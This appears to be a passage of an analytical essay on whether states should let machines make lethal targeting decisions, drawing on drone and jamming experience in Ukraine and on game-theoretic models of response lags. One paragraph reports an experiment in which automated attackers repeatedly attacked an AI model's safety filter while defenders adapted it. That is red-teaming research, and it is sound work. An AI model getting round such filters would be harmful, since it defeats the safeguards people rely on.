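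Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, gave Congress a steeper decline in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), from 70 per cent to 6 per cent after six weeks. He took his figures from a researcher at RUSI, a British defence think tank. The figures are clearly rough, since his written and spoken testimony differ. Defense One (2024) reported that he told the hearing the fall had taken "a few months". His written statement says a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before Russian jamming makes it useless, but at the hearing he said three weeks.

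The Ukrainian assessment also has problems. Crews fired far fewer shells towards the end, and nobody observed where many of them landed. Some Western shells that do not rely on GPS also became less effective, for unknown reasons, so jamming may not explain the whole decline. Still, both accounts describe a very accurate weapon that became nearly useless in less than a year.

Jamming does not always stay effective for long. American JDAM guided bombs reached Ukraine in February 2023, and their success rate fell within weeks, with some missing by more than a kilometre. The manufacturer delivered better guidance in May, but Russia increased its jamming and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, the rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39s, another type of American bomb, hit their targets. More recently, Russian guided bombs have become more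 accurate despite Ukrainian jamming, and Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit modernised satellite navigation.

A jammer can be cheap, but it is easy to find because it has to broadcast. Ukrainian units sometimes destroy known jammers with drones before launching guided rockets. Designers can also give a weapon a second way to navigate. Britain's Storm Shadow missile, for example, compares the ground below with a stored map. Neither response requires a machine to choose the target.

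### Machine guidance in the final approach

Jamming hurts a drone that needs a pilot more than one that doesn't. Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. If a truck carries a jammer that blocks radio signals within 500 metres, the pilot of a drone attacking it loses control on the final approach, when the drone needs the most careful steering.

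Developers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. If the software can recognise a truck only from 300 metres, the jammer cuts off the pilot before the software can lock on. According to CSIS, the lock-on range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre, so the pilot can select the truck before the drone reaches the jammed area.

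CSIS reports that machine guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with a module that cost about $70. If each drone costs $500, a hit would cost $2,500 without the module and about $710 with it.

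Those numbers probably overstate the technology's benefit. The brigade's data were preliminary, and much of the CSIS study rests on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Units didn't receive the modules at random, so skilled units may have received them first. Attacks also count as successful if they land within a reasonable distance of the target, which might not destroy a tank. But even half the reported improvement would be large.

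About 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's new drones had machine guidance in 2024, and Breaking Defense reported an estimate that the military wanted it in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that FPV drones got machine guidance on a large scale in 2025, and that larger drones that attack supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front followed in 2026.

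### Speed or jamming?

Ukraine adopted self-guiding drones mainly because of jamming, according to software programmers and pilots. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* lists resistance to jamming first among the benefits, and a pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* said he had "absolutely no way" of hitting a tank 20 km away without the software. CSIS also cites shortages of soldiers and skill. Learning to fly a self-guiding drone can take less than a day.

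Speed was at most a secondary benefit. Software can help a pilot choose quickly among several targets, but a drone that takes ten minutes to reach the front does not get there any sooner by steering itself for the last kilometre.

A person still chooses the particular target with this kind of guidance, so it isn't delegation. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Russian Tyuvik drone this way, with an operator selecting the target and the drone striking it on its own. But the operator may lose the veto. A drone flying at 100 km an hour takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre. If jamming cuts the link, the operator cannot call off the attack during that time, even if an ambulance drives up.

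Jamming over a wider area can also prevent a person from approving the strike. If the operator loses contact when the drone is 50 km from the target, the drone cannot send back a picture for anyone to judge. A person can still make the engagement decision before launch by giving the drone the coordinates of a fixed target, such as a power station. But coordinates are little use against a truck that has moved since launch, so the attacker has to let the drone find its own target or give up the attack.

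Russia seems to be moving toward autonomous drones that jamming can't stop. Two electronic-warfare "domes" over Kyiv stop Shahed attack drones that depend on satellite or radio signals, but autonomous ones still get through, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. She does not say that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Russian officers could have chosen them in advance, since many targets in a city don't move.

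A countermeasure can lead the other side to remove humans from targeting decisions. Jamming by Ukraine and Russia made remotely controlled drones less useful, which gave each side a reason to build drones that need no remote control. A state that wants its rival to keep human approval has some reason not to jam the rival's control links, but an army under attack is unlikely to hold back.

Armies can also protect the link between pilot and drone. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, often many kilometres long, which carries the picture and the commands. Nobody can jam it, so a human pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, but StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share of drones controlled this way at 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia.

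### Too many targets

Saturation means sending more weapons than the defence can stop. The defence is usually limited by its ammunition, so deciding faster helps only a little. Suppose a battery with 40 interceptors faces ten missiles and 60 decoys that look like them. If it fires one interceptor at each target until it runs out, and never misses, it will stop about six of the missiles. Deciding faster would not change that number, though better sensors could.

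This tactic is affordable because drones are cheap. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, when its industry produced 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Russia now launches hundreds of drones and missiles at Ukraine in a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*.

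The defender needs weapons nearly as cheap as the drones they shoot down. Ukraine uses interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that chase an incoming drone and ram it or explode beside it. Altmann and Sauer listed lasers and microwaves as other possibilities in 2017, and Kryzhanivska reported in November that a Ukrainian laser had shot down its first jet-powered drone.

These jet-powered drones gave Russia an advantage in 2026 because they fly faster than the propeller-driven ones that Ukraine had learned to stop. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of them escaped interception at the beginning of the summer. By early December, Ukraine was stopping 77 per cent of them, or 80 per cent according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi. If half of the drones got through in June and a fifth in December, Russia had to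 launch 250 in December to get as many through as it did with 100 in June.

*Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Drapatyi still called the remaining fifth "a bloody awful situation". Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned in October that problems with Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened the defence's progress.

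A saturation attack can also push the defender to delegate targeting decisions to machines, because officers may not have time to judge each of several hundred targets, and extra crews will not help much if the targets all arrive at once.

### How long did each innovation last?

| Innovation | Early result | Later result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shells, 2023 | 50 to 70% hit | 6 to 10% hit | Six weeks to several months |
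| JDAM bombs, 2023 | Surprised Russia | Hit rate fell | A few weeks |
| JDAM bombs with better guidance, 2023 | More resistant to jamming | Lowest hit rate | About two months |
| Russian jet-powered drones, 2026 | Almost 50% got through | 20 to 23% got through | About six months |
| Machine guidance in the final approach | 70 to 80% successful | Still spreading in July 2026 | More than a year |

Patt says a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for only about two weeks, before countermeasures appear. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post they expected weapons that worked well in 2024 to lose their effectiveness within a year. Both estimates can be right, because the first countermeasure usually removes only part of the advantage.

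Machine guidance has lasted longer than the others, probably because it was designed to defeat jammers, which both armies already had in large numbers. Russia can't stop a drone by jamming a link the drone no longer needs. It has to hide the truck, cover the road with nets or shoot the drone down, all of which take more work than switching on a jammer. A faster side might likewise keep its lead for years if the obvious countermeasures don't work.

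The table also leaves out weapons that kept working and attracted less attention. Ukraine had fought a full-scale war for a year before Excalibur's decline, so both armies had practice adapting. In the first weeks of a new war, a rival might respond much more slowly.

### Surviving the first blow

A countermeasure that takes six weeks does not help a country that loses its air force on the first day. That country needs protection already in place, usually dispersal, hardening and reserves. These reduce what the faster side can win before the slower side responds, although they do not make the faster side's weapons less effective.

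A slower side can limit the damage from a fast first strike by dispersing or hiding its forces. If an air force keeps 48 aircraft at two bases, an attacker that can hit two bases before anybody reacts destroys them all. If the aircraft are spread evenly over 12 bases, the same attack destroys eight. Ukraine moved many aircraft and mobile air-defence launchers shortly before Russia invaded in February 2022, and enough of them survived the opening strikes to keep fighting. Missile submarines are the extreme case, because an attacker has to find them before it can destroy them, however quickly it makes decisions.

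Dispersal is expensive because every base needs fuel, guards and mechanics. It also makes a force more dependent on its radio links. If the enemy jams those links, headquarters may have to delegate the decision to fire to each base, but it can give that authority to junior officers rather than machines.

Hardening means putting aircraft in concrete shelters or moving command posts underground. The attacker then needs heavier or more accurate weapons, and usually one for each shelter. Hardening works well against small drones, which carry only a few kilograms of explosive, and less well against large bombs.

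Reserves are forces that stay out of the first battle. Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so holding back a third of it leaves the rest with only about 44 per cent of the full army's strength. A country that keeps large reserves may therefore lose the opening battle more badly, but it can fight a second one. This makes sense if it expects to have found a way to counter the enemy's advantage by then.

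### Can machines adapt faster than people can find countermeasures?

The most serious objection to relying on countermeasures is that the faster side will learn to overcome them. If software can retrain itself overnight, a decoy that works one day may fail the next, and the slower side will run out of new countermeasures.

Experiments give this some support. In *RvB* (2026), automated attackers and defenders took turns attacking and defending an AI model's safety filter. *RvB* reports that over four rounds, the share of new attacks the filter blocked rose from zero to 45 per cent, and that the filter also got better at stopping old ones. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), opposing robot programs changed in response to each other for eight generations. Programs recovered from some attacks, but certain failures kept returning.

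Retraining is also only one of the steps an army has to take to adapt. If it takes seven days to notice that its weapons are missing their targets, three to collect examples of the new decoy, two to retrain the software, six to test it and three to send it to thousands of drones, adapting takes 21 days. Cutting the retraining to an hour would save about two of them. The army could skip the tests, but then it might send out a drone that ignores the decoys and attacks the army's own trucks.

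How a side organises its programmers and manufacturers therefore matters a great deal. Patt says that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers were about 50 per cent effective, while those that relied on companies for changes struggled to reach 20 per cent. According to CSIS, Skydio, an American manufacturer whose drones failed under Russian jamming in 2022, made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while developing a better model.

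Retraining software does little against countermeasures that empty a launcher or require a heavier warhead than a small drone carries. Decoys and crafted images are more vulnerable to quick retraining, because defeating them mostly requires recognising a pattern.

The slower side can use AI as well. An army whose officers approve every attack can still use software to design decoys, search captured drones for weaknesses and update its jammers overnight. Adapting quickly depends on good programmers and plenty of computing power, and a state can have both without delegating any engagement decisions to machines.

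Delegation might help a force adapt by giving it experience. A force that lets its drones choose targets in combat will collect real examples of their mistakes and of the tricks that fool them. A force that leaves targeting decisions to its officers can get much of the same information by running the software alongside them and recording where they disagree with it. But it will not learn how an enemy behaves towards unsupervised drones until it sends some out.

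## How does the length of the advantage change the choice between restraint and delegation?

The longer a rival takes to respond, the more likely the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game. The same two rivals could therefore be in an assurance game over cheap drones and in a prisoner's dilemma over a network that takes years to copy.

The choice between limiting lethal autonomous weapons and deploying them is a prisoner's dilemma only if each side would do better by deploying even when sure of the other's restraint. That depends partly on how soon the other side could catch up. Writers on military AI often assume a particular game before checking the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, presents these weapons as a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister and a rival each choose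 between verifiable limits and rapid deployment.

### Exploiting and being exploited

The standard account of how payoffs affect cooperation between states is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they would gain little by exploiting a cooperative rival and lose little if the rival exploited them. It also helps if mutual cooperation is valuable, if mutual defection is costly, and if each side expects the other to cooperate.

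Jervis thought the fear of being exploited did the most damage. A state that can survive being cheated has what he calls a "margin of time and error". It can wait to see what its rival does and still respond in time, so it doesn't have to arm at the first ambiguous sign of a threat. His example is the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

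Jervis points out that the gains from exploitation are small if a state can't turn more or better arms into something it wants, such as territory. The American campaign against Iran shows how far a state with better arms can be from getting what it wants.

Jervis also gives an example of how a government can leave restraint out of its reasoning. In 1903 a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. It favoured building but, as he notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Robert Work's question about rivals who "go to Terminators" has a similar gap, because it assumes a rival has already delegated.

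Jervis's argument shows whether each payoff favors restraint or delegation, but it does not account for time. The length of a lead matters because a state benefits from delegating alone only until its rival responds.

### A model of the response lag

The model that follows is illustrative. Nobody has measured the quantities in it, and the numbers are invented to show how they work together. It uses five:

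- *a* is what a state gains each year while it alone delegates.
- *b* is what its rival loses each year during that time.
- *c* is what each side loses each year once both delegate, with *b* larger than *c*.
- *L* is the response lag, in years, after which the rival delegates too.
- *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a state cares about later years than about the present.

The yearly gain *a* counts even in peacetime because it is the value of being faster in a war multiplied by the chance of war that year. If being faster would be worth 100 points in a war, and the chance of war is 4 per cent a year, then *a* is 4. The loss *c* is the harm from the faster and less controllable war that Scharre fears, also multiplied by the chance that it happens.

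With a discount rate of 0.1, a point next year is worth about 10 per cent less than a point today, and one point every year for ever is worth 10 points now (1/*r*). The model also needs the share of all that future value which falls within the response lag:

q = 1 − e^(−rL)

For a lag of one year, *q* is a little under 10 per cent. For five years it is 39 per cent.

The four outcomes are then worth:

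- Mutual restraint: R = 0
- Delegating alone: T = [aq − c(1 − q)]/r
- Mutual delegation: P = −c/r
- Being caught out: S = −[bq + c(1 − q)]/r

When one state delegates first, it gains *a* per year and its rival loses *b* per year until the rival also delegates. After that, each state loses *c* per year.

Since *b* is larger than *c*, holding back while the rival delegates is worse than delegating at the same time for any lag above zero. The difference, P − S, is q(b − c)/r. A state that is sure its rival will delegate should therefore delegate too, as in both games.

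The games differ in what a state should do if its rival holds back. Delegating alone beats mutual restraint when T is above zero, so when aq is larger than c(1 − q). Rearranging gives the condition:

q > c/(a + c)

If *q* is above this threshold, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below, they are in an assurance game.

With a = 4, b = 4, c = 1 and r = 0.1, the threshold for *q* is 0.2, which corresponds to a response lag of about 2.2 years. At that lag, the gains made during the lead and the losses afterwards are each worth 8 points today, so going first yields a net gain only if the lead lasts longer.

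| Response lag | Delegating alone (T) | Being caught out (S) | Mutual delegation (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −5.2 | −12.9 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 2 years | −0.9 | −15.4 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 5 years | 9.7 | −21.8 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The weapons and the yearly payoffs are the same in every row. At any single moment, a state does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. It gains 4 instead of nothing if the rival shows restraint, and loses 1 instead of 4 if the rival delegates. A quick response from the rival can turn this into an assurance game, because each state must then weigh a short gain against a long loss.

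James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) uses almost the same model to study when states keep agreements. In it, a state that breaks a deal gains until the other side detects the breach and responds, and then both sides stop cooperating for good. If the payoff from mutual cooperation is set at zero, his condition for a deal to hold gives the same threshold of 2.2 years. He calls the delay a detection lag, and *L* also has to include the time it takes to notice. A rival that could follow within a week of finding out still has a long response lag if it takes two years to find out.

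### How much trust does restraint need?

In an assurance game, a state should hold back if it trusts its rival enough to do the same, and the trust it needs rises with the response lag. With a lag of three months, restraint is the better choice if there is more than an 8 per cent chance that the rival will also hold back. With a lag of one year, the chance has to be above 35 per cent. With two years, it has to be above 85 per cent, even though mutual restraint is still each side's preferred outcome.

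Game theorists often compare the two choices for a player who has no idea what the other will do and so treats both possibilities as equally likely. The choice that does better under that assumption is risk-dominant. Restraint then has an average value of S/2, since R is zero, and delegation has an average value of (T + P)/2. Delegation is risk-dominant when T + P is greater than S, which simplifies to:

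q > c/(a + b)

With the same numbers, this threshold is 0.125, or a lag of about 1.3 years. If the lag is between 1.3 and 2.2 years, the rivals are in an assurance game in which delegation is risk-dominant, so two governments that both want mutual restraint could easily both end up delegating.

The loss from being caught out, *b*, appears only in this second condition, because only a state that is unsure of its rival's restraint has to worry about being caught out. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, measure the risk of cooperating by comparing it with the safe choice of always defecting. In an earlier version of the paper, they criticise the usual theory of repeated prisoner's dilemmas for ignoring what players lose when they are cheated. Once they include that loss, they find many cases in which cooperation is possible in theory but always risk-dominated by defection.

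*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined laboratory data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made more than 157,000 choices. People cooperated more when cooperation could in theory last, but that alone was not enough to make most of them cooperate. Cooperation was high only when it remained a good choice despite considerable doubt about what the other player would do.

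This shows where Jervis's margin of time fits in the model. Suppose both states lower *b* from 4 to 2 by dispersing their aircraft and hardening their command posts. The lag at which delegation becomes risk-dominant rises from 1.3 to 1.8 years, while the prisoner's dilemma still begins at 2.2. If the same measures also halve what a faster side can gain, the two thresholds rise to 2.9 and 4.1 years. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. The Soviet Union would then have less reason to fear being exploited.

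### How much do the numbers matter?

The thresholds of 1.3 and 2.2 years depend heavily on the payoffs, so they have no significance of their own. The next table shows this by changing one number in each row and keeping the others the same.

| Change | Delegation is risk-dominant above | Prisoner's dilemma above |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = b = 4, c = 1, r = 0.1) | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Mutual delegation costs twice as much (c = 2) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years |
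| Mutual delegation costs half as much (c = 0.5) | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| A sole delegator gains twice as much (a = 8) | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| States care more about the future (r = 0.05) | 2.7 years | 4.5 years |
| States care much less about the future (r = 0.3) | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |

A government's choice depends as much on how dangerous it thinks mutual delegation would be as on how long it expects its own lead to last. An air force that expects fast machines to make war only slightly more dangerous has a small *c*, so a lead of little more than a year would tempt it to delegate. One that expects accidents and runaway escalation would need a lead of several years.

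With the original numbers, a lag as long as Germany's 34 months behind HMS Dreadnought would create a prisoner's dilemma, while one as short as Britain's five months after the first chlorine attack would fall well inside the assurance game. Restraint needs the least trust when the rival only has to switch off human approvals in a system it has already tested to catch up. The most worrying leads are therefore those that depend on equipment, trained units or networks that a rival can't assemble quickly.

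The discount rate depends partly on politics. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, suggests that leaders in their final term care less about the future than leaders who expect to be re-elected. A government that expects a war within months would also give little weight to what happens years later. Under the model, such a government would delegate to gain a lead that a more secure government would ignore.

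Caring about the future does not always favor restraint. Fearon points out that it makes an agreement easier to keep but can make it harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, studies declining states, for which greater concern about the future can be a reason to fight now. A government that expects to fall permanently behind might likewise see it as a reason to delegate now.

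The assumption that *b* is larger than *c* can also fail, because mutual delegation may be so dangerous that a state would rather stay slower than join in. Jervis notes that when mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If *b* is 4 and *c* is 6, the slower side loses 4 a year by keeping human approval and 6 by dropping it, so it does not delegate. The first to delegate then keeps its gain of 4 a year permanently, which is worth 40 points today. Making mutual delegation more frightening therefore supports restraint only up to a point, beyond which each side has a reason to go first and leave the other to back down.

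### A short lead that wins something permanent

A faster side might use a short lead to take something it can keep, such as an island, or to destroy a fleet its rival would need a decade to rebuild. The discussion so far has covered only benefits that end when the rival catches up.

Suppose one side delegates alone and has a chance *p* of winning a prize worth *V* before its rival responds. Delegating is then worth T + pV. With a response lag of one year, T is −5.2, so the prisoner's dilemma returns when pV exceeds 5.2. If the prize is worth 100 points, a chance of just over 5 per cent is enough. With a lag of three months, T is −8.8, and the same prize requires a chance of almost 9 per cent.

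Fear can lead a government to delegate at an even lower *p*. If the loser of such a war loses 100 points and the lag is one year, delegation becomes risk-dominant once *p* passes 1.2 per cent. Both sides would still prefer mutual restraint, but a government with no idea what its rival intends would do better to delegate.

A permanent victory removes the threat of a response. Fearon explains that conditional retaliation fails when one move leaves the victim too weak to retaliate effectively. Oye similarly says that a surprise attack resembles a game played only once. Shortening the response lag doesn't fully solve this problem. Even if the lag shrank almost to nothing, T would fall only to −10, so a 10 per cent chance of winning 100 points would be enough to restore the dilemma.

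In practice, *p* should usually fall as the lag gets shorter. If opportunities for a decisive victory come up at random, a state with a month's lead will have far fewer of them than a state with a year's lead. The exception is an attacker that plans its war for the day it switches to automatic targeting, because it needs the lead to last only as long as the opening battle.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme version of the prize, in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work). The winner dominates in every field, and the loser receives almost nothing and can't retaliate. Under those assumptions, even the prospect of a very severe disaster doesn't persuade anyone to wait, because waiting does nothing to prevent it. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which an attacker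 that fails to destroy its enemy's weapons suffers retaliation.

Faster targeting between nuclear powers is closer to the standoff. The expected value of trying for the prize is then pV − (1 − p)D, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the prize and *D* is the loss from a failed attempt. If a one-year lead is worth 100 and the loss from failure is 1,000, the attempt is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 91 per cent. Below that, a state would not make the attempt, and the prize would not add to the temptation to delegate.

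The decisive-victory argument is therefore strongest against a rival without nuclear weapons, or over a prize small enough that a nuclear power might not retaliate for it, perhaps an island seized quickly. Writers on the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, disagree about much the same issue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work that treats that race as a problem of trust instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and work that questions whether winning it would bring a decisive advantage.

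### A rival that answers with a countermeasure

A rival that relies on countermeasures instead of delegating protects itself from further losses, but it also removes the punishment that made going first unattractive. Since the rival never delegates, the two sides never reach the state in which both lose *c* a year. The sole delegator gains *a* a year until the countermeasure works and nothing afterwards. If delegating costs it *k* in total, going first is worth:

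T = aq/r − k

*k* includes spending on the system, the system's attacks on the state's own troops, civilian deaths and the anger of allies. With a = 4 and r = 0.1, a one-year lead is worth 3.8 points before subtracting *k*, so a state would still be tempted to delegate unless *k* was above 3.8. If the rival followed instead, the same lead would leave the state that went first 5.2 points worse off.

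Much shorter leads bring very little gain. The gain is about 0.5 points if a countermeasure takes six weeks and only 0.15 if it takes two, so even a modest *k* would make delegation a bad idea. A countermeasure that a rival prepares in advance reduces the gain further, since the lag is close to zero.

The choice also depends on whether the state can reverse its decision to delegate. If delegation is permanent, a loss of 0.38 points a year adds up to 3.8 points, so a yearly loss of less than a tenth of the yearly gain would cancel a one-year lead. A state that could restore human approval as soon as the countermeasure appeared would bear the loss for only one year, so the loss would have to reach 4 points a year to cancel the gain.

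Countermeasures also change what the slower side should do. With a one-year lag and *b* equal to 4, the slower side loses 3.8 points before its countermeasure works, plus whatever the countermeasure costs. If both sides delegated, it would lose 10. The slower side therefore has no reason to delegate in return unless the countermeasure is very expensive. If *k* is below 3.8, the game is Chicken, because each side wants to delegate alone but neither wants to delegate if the other does. If *k* is above 3.8, restraint is better whatever the rival does.

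This assumes that the countermeasure removes the whole advantage, which is rare. If decoys and jammers remove four fifths of it, the delegator keeps 0.8 points in each year after the first. A one-year head start is then worth 11 points instead of 3.8. Unless the rival also threatens to delegate in response, a partial countermeasure may do little to discourage a state from delegating first.

A rival that can both blunt the advantage and delegate in response is in a much better position. Suppose it can blunt the advantage after three months and delegate after two years. The side that goes first would gain about 1 point in the first three months, nothing more until the end of the second year, and then lose 1 point a year, for a total of −7.2. Without the early countermeasure, the total would be −0.9, close enough to zero that a small error in the estimates could change the decision. But the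 threat to delegate has to be believable. A rival fully protected by its countermeasure would only hurt itself by delegating, so the other side might not take the threat seriously. The threat is more believable if the countermeasure is likely to lose its effect, as many in Ukraine have.

### An experiment with faster and slower responses

*A Continuous Dilemma*, an economics experiment by Friedman and Oprea (2012), tested whether students cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when they can respond to each other faster. This is similar to running the same arms race several times with different response lags, which nobody can do.

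Their software paired students anonymously for rounds of 60 seconds, and each student could choose to cooperate or defect. While both cooperated, each earned points at a rate of 10. If only one defected, that student earned 14 or 18 and the other earned nothing. If both defected, each earned 4 or 8. The game had four versions, one for each combination of these payoffs. After each round the software assigned everyone a new partner, and most sessions lasted 32 rounds.

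The economists kept the payoffs and the length of the rounds the same and changed only how often the students could respond. In the continuous version, students saw each other's choices immediately and could switch at any time. In the second version, each round had eight steps of 7.5 seconds, and students learned what their partner had done only at the end of each step. In the third, they made a single choice for the whole round. The table shows the share of time that both students in the median pair cooperated, excluding the first 12 rounds.

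| Earnings from defecting alone / when both defect | Continuous | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In the continuous version, students usually responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, or 1 per cent of the round. Defecting early therefore earned almost nothing. Almost half of the students never stopped cooperating, and most of those who did waited until the last three seconds, when their partner had little time to punish them.

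The results with eight steps fit the response-lag model in another way. Cooperation disappeared whenever students could still earn 8 points while both defected. In the model's terms, *c* was then only 2, so students had little to lose from a breakdown. When *c* was 6, cooperation survived at least half the time, even with the larger temptation to defect.

In later sessions, Friedman and Oprea used the version with payoffs of 18 and 4 and divided the round into between two and 60 steps. With two or four steps, the median pair hardly cooperated. Cooperation rose steadily as the steps became shorter, and with 60 one-second steps it came close to the continuous level. Using a formula they had derived beforehand, they predicted about 47 per cent cooperation with eight steps, 72 per cent with 15 and 93 per cent with 60, and the results were close to these predictions. They acknowledge that the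 formula depends on simplifying assumptions they could not fully justify, such as leaving out more complicated strategies.

*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) reports similar results from students in Bologna who played a prisoner's dilemma with almost instant responses. In rounds that always lasted 60 seconds, the median cooperation rate was 91 per cent once the students had some practice.

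Bigoni and colleagues also tried rounds that ended at random times. This is closer to international politics, since states don't know when a rivalry will end. When rounds lasted 60 seconds on average, the uncertainty made hardly any difference. When they lasted 20 seconds on average, median cooperation over the whole session was 47 per cent, compared with 79 per cent in rounds that always lasted 20 seconds. They think the unpredictable short rounds made it harder for students to learn that cooperation paid. Fast responses may therefore be less reassuring to rivals who think their relationship could end abruptly, for example in a war.

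These experiments are good evidence that response speed can change behaviour even when nothing else about a game changes. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly states would have to respond, because the subjects were students who earned an average of $17.50 in an afternoon, and there is no good reason to think that governments would behave like them. If the proportions did carry over to a 50-year rivalry, a response lag of 1 per cent would be six months and a lag of 12.5 per cent more than six years.

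The students could also undo their mistakes. When a player defected before the last ten seconds of the continuous game, that player returned to cooperation first in 82 per cent of cases. The experiment has nothing like the prize *V* because no defection could eliminate the other player, whereas a state that has lost its fleet can't restore the earlier situation by forgiving its rival.

Each student could see what the other was doing and could respond by pressing a key. Oye warns that governments may fail to recognise defection, or may be unable to respond because their own organisations resist it. Arms manufacturers and defence planners, for instance, dislike cancelling weapons. A state with the technical means to respond quickly could therefore still be delayed by politics.

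Practice may be the largest difference, because two governments deciding whether to delegate targeting will be playing their first game, while people in the experiments played repeatedly. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their combined data to estimate the effect of raising the chance of another round with the same partner from about 10 to 90 per cent. In people's first game, this increased cooperation by about 13 percentage points. By their fifteenth, it increased cooperation by 61 points, because they had learned what happened when they cooperated and when they didn't.

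## What happens when states do not know how large the advantage is?

Nobody has fought a war in which both sides let machines make engagement decisions, so governments have to guess how much delegating first is worth and how soon a rival would respond. One general staff might expect a response lag of 18 months while its rival's staff expects 30. In the payoff model's example, an 18-month lag produces an assurance game and a 30-month lag produces a prisoner's dilemma. Each government therefore has to guess which game it is playing and which game its rival thinks they are playing.

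### How a small doubt spreads

Two states can both prefer mutual restraint, both know it, and still delegate. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) shows how. In its model, each state privately receives a slightly inaccurate signal of whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and then both states choose once, simultaneously. The paper studies uncertainty about whether military technology favours attack or defence, but the signal could equally be an intelligence estimate of how long a lead in delegation would last.

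Being caught out is worth nothing to a state in this model, mutual delegation is worth something, and mutual restraint is worth more. As usual, delegating alone beats mutual restraint only in the prisoner's dilemma. Within the stag hunt, two differences decide what a state should do:

- *g* = R − T is what a state loses by delegating when its rival holds back.
- *h* = P − S is what it loses by holding back when its rival delegates.

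A state should delegate if it thinks the chance that its rival will delegate exceeds *g*/(*g* + *h*). If *g* is 1 and *h* is 4, a chance of more than 20 per cent is enough.

The result also requires states' beliefs to meet two conditions. A state that receives a bad enough signal must be certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that receives any better signal must think the chance that its rival received a worse signal than its own is greater than g/(g + h).

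When both parts hold, every state delegates, however good its signal. The proof supposes the opposite and finds a contradiction:

1. A state with a very bad signal is certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it delegates.
2. Suppose that some states with better signals keep restraint, and take the one with the worst signal among them.
3. Any rival with a worse signal than that delegates.
4. The chance of facing such a rival is greater than g/(g + h), so this state should delegate too.
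5. No state can therefore be the most nervous one that still keeps restraint, which means that none keeps it.

### The two-year and one-year leads

With a response lag of two years, the example's payoffs give *g* = 0.9 and *h* = 5.4. A state should then delegate if it thinks its rival has more than about a 15 per cent chance of delegating.

In two of the paper's examples, the errors in the signals vary continuously, and a state always thinks its rival is equally likely to have a worse signal or a better one. That 50 per cent probability is well above the 15 per cent threshold, so restraint breaks down.

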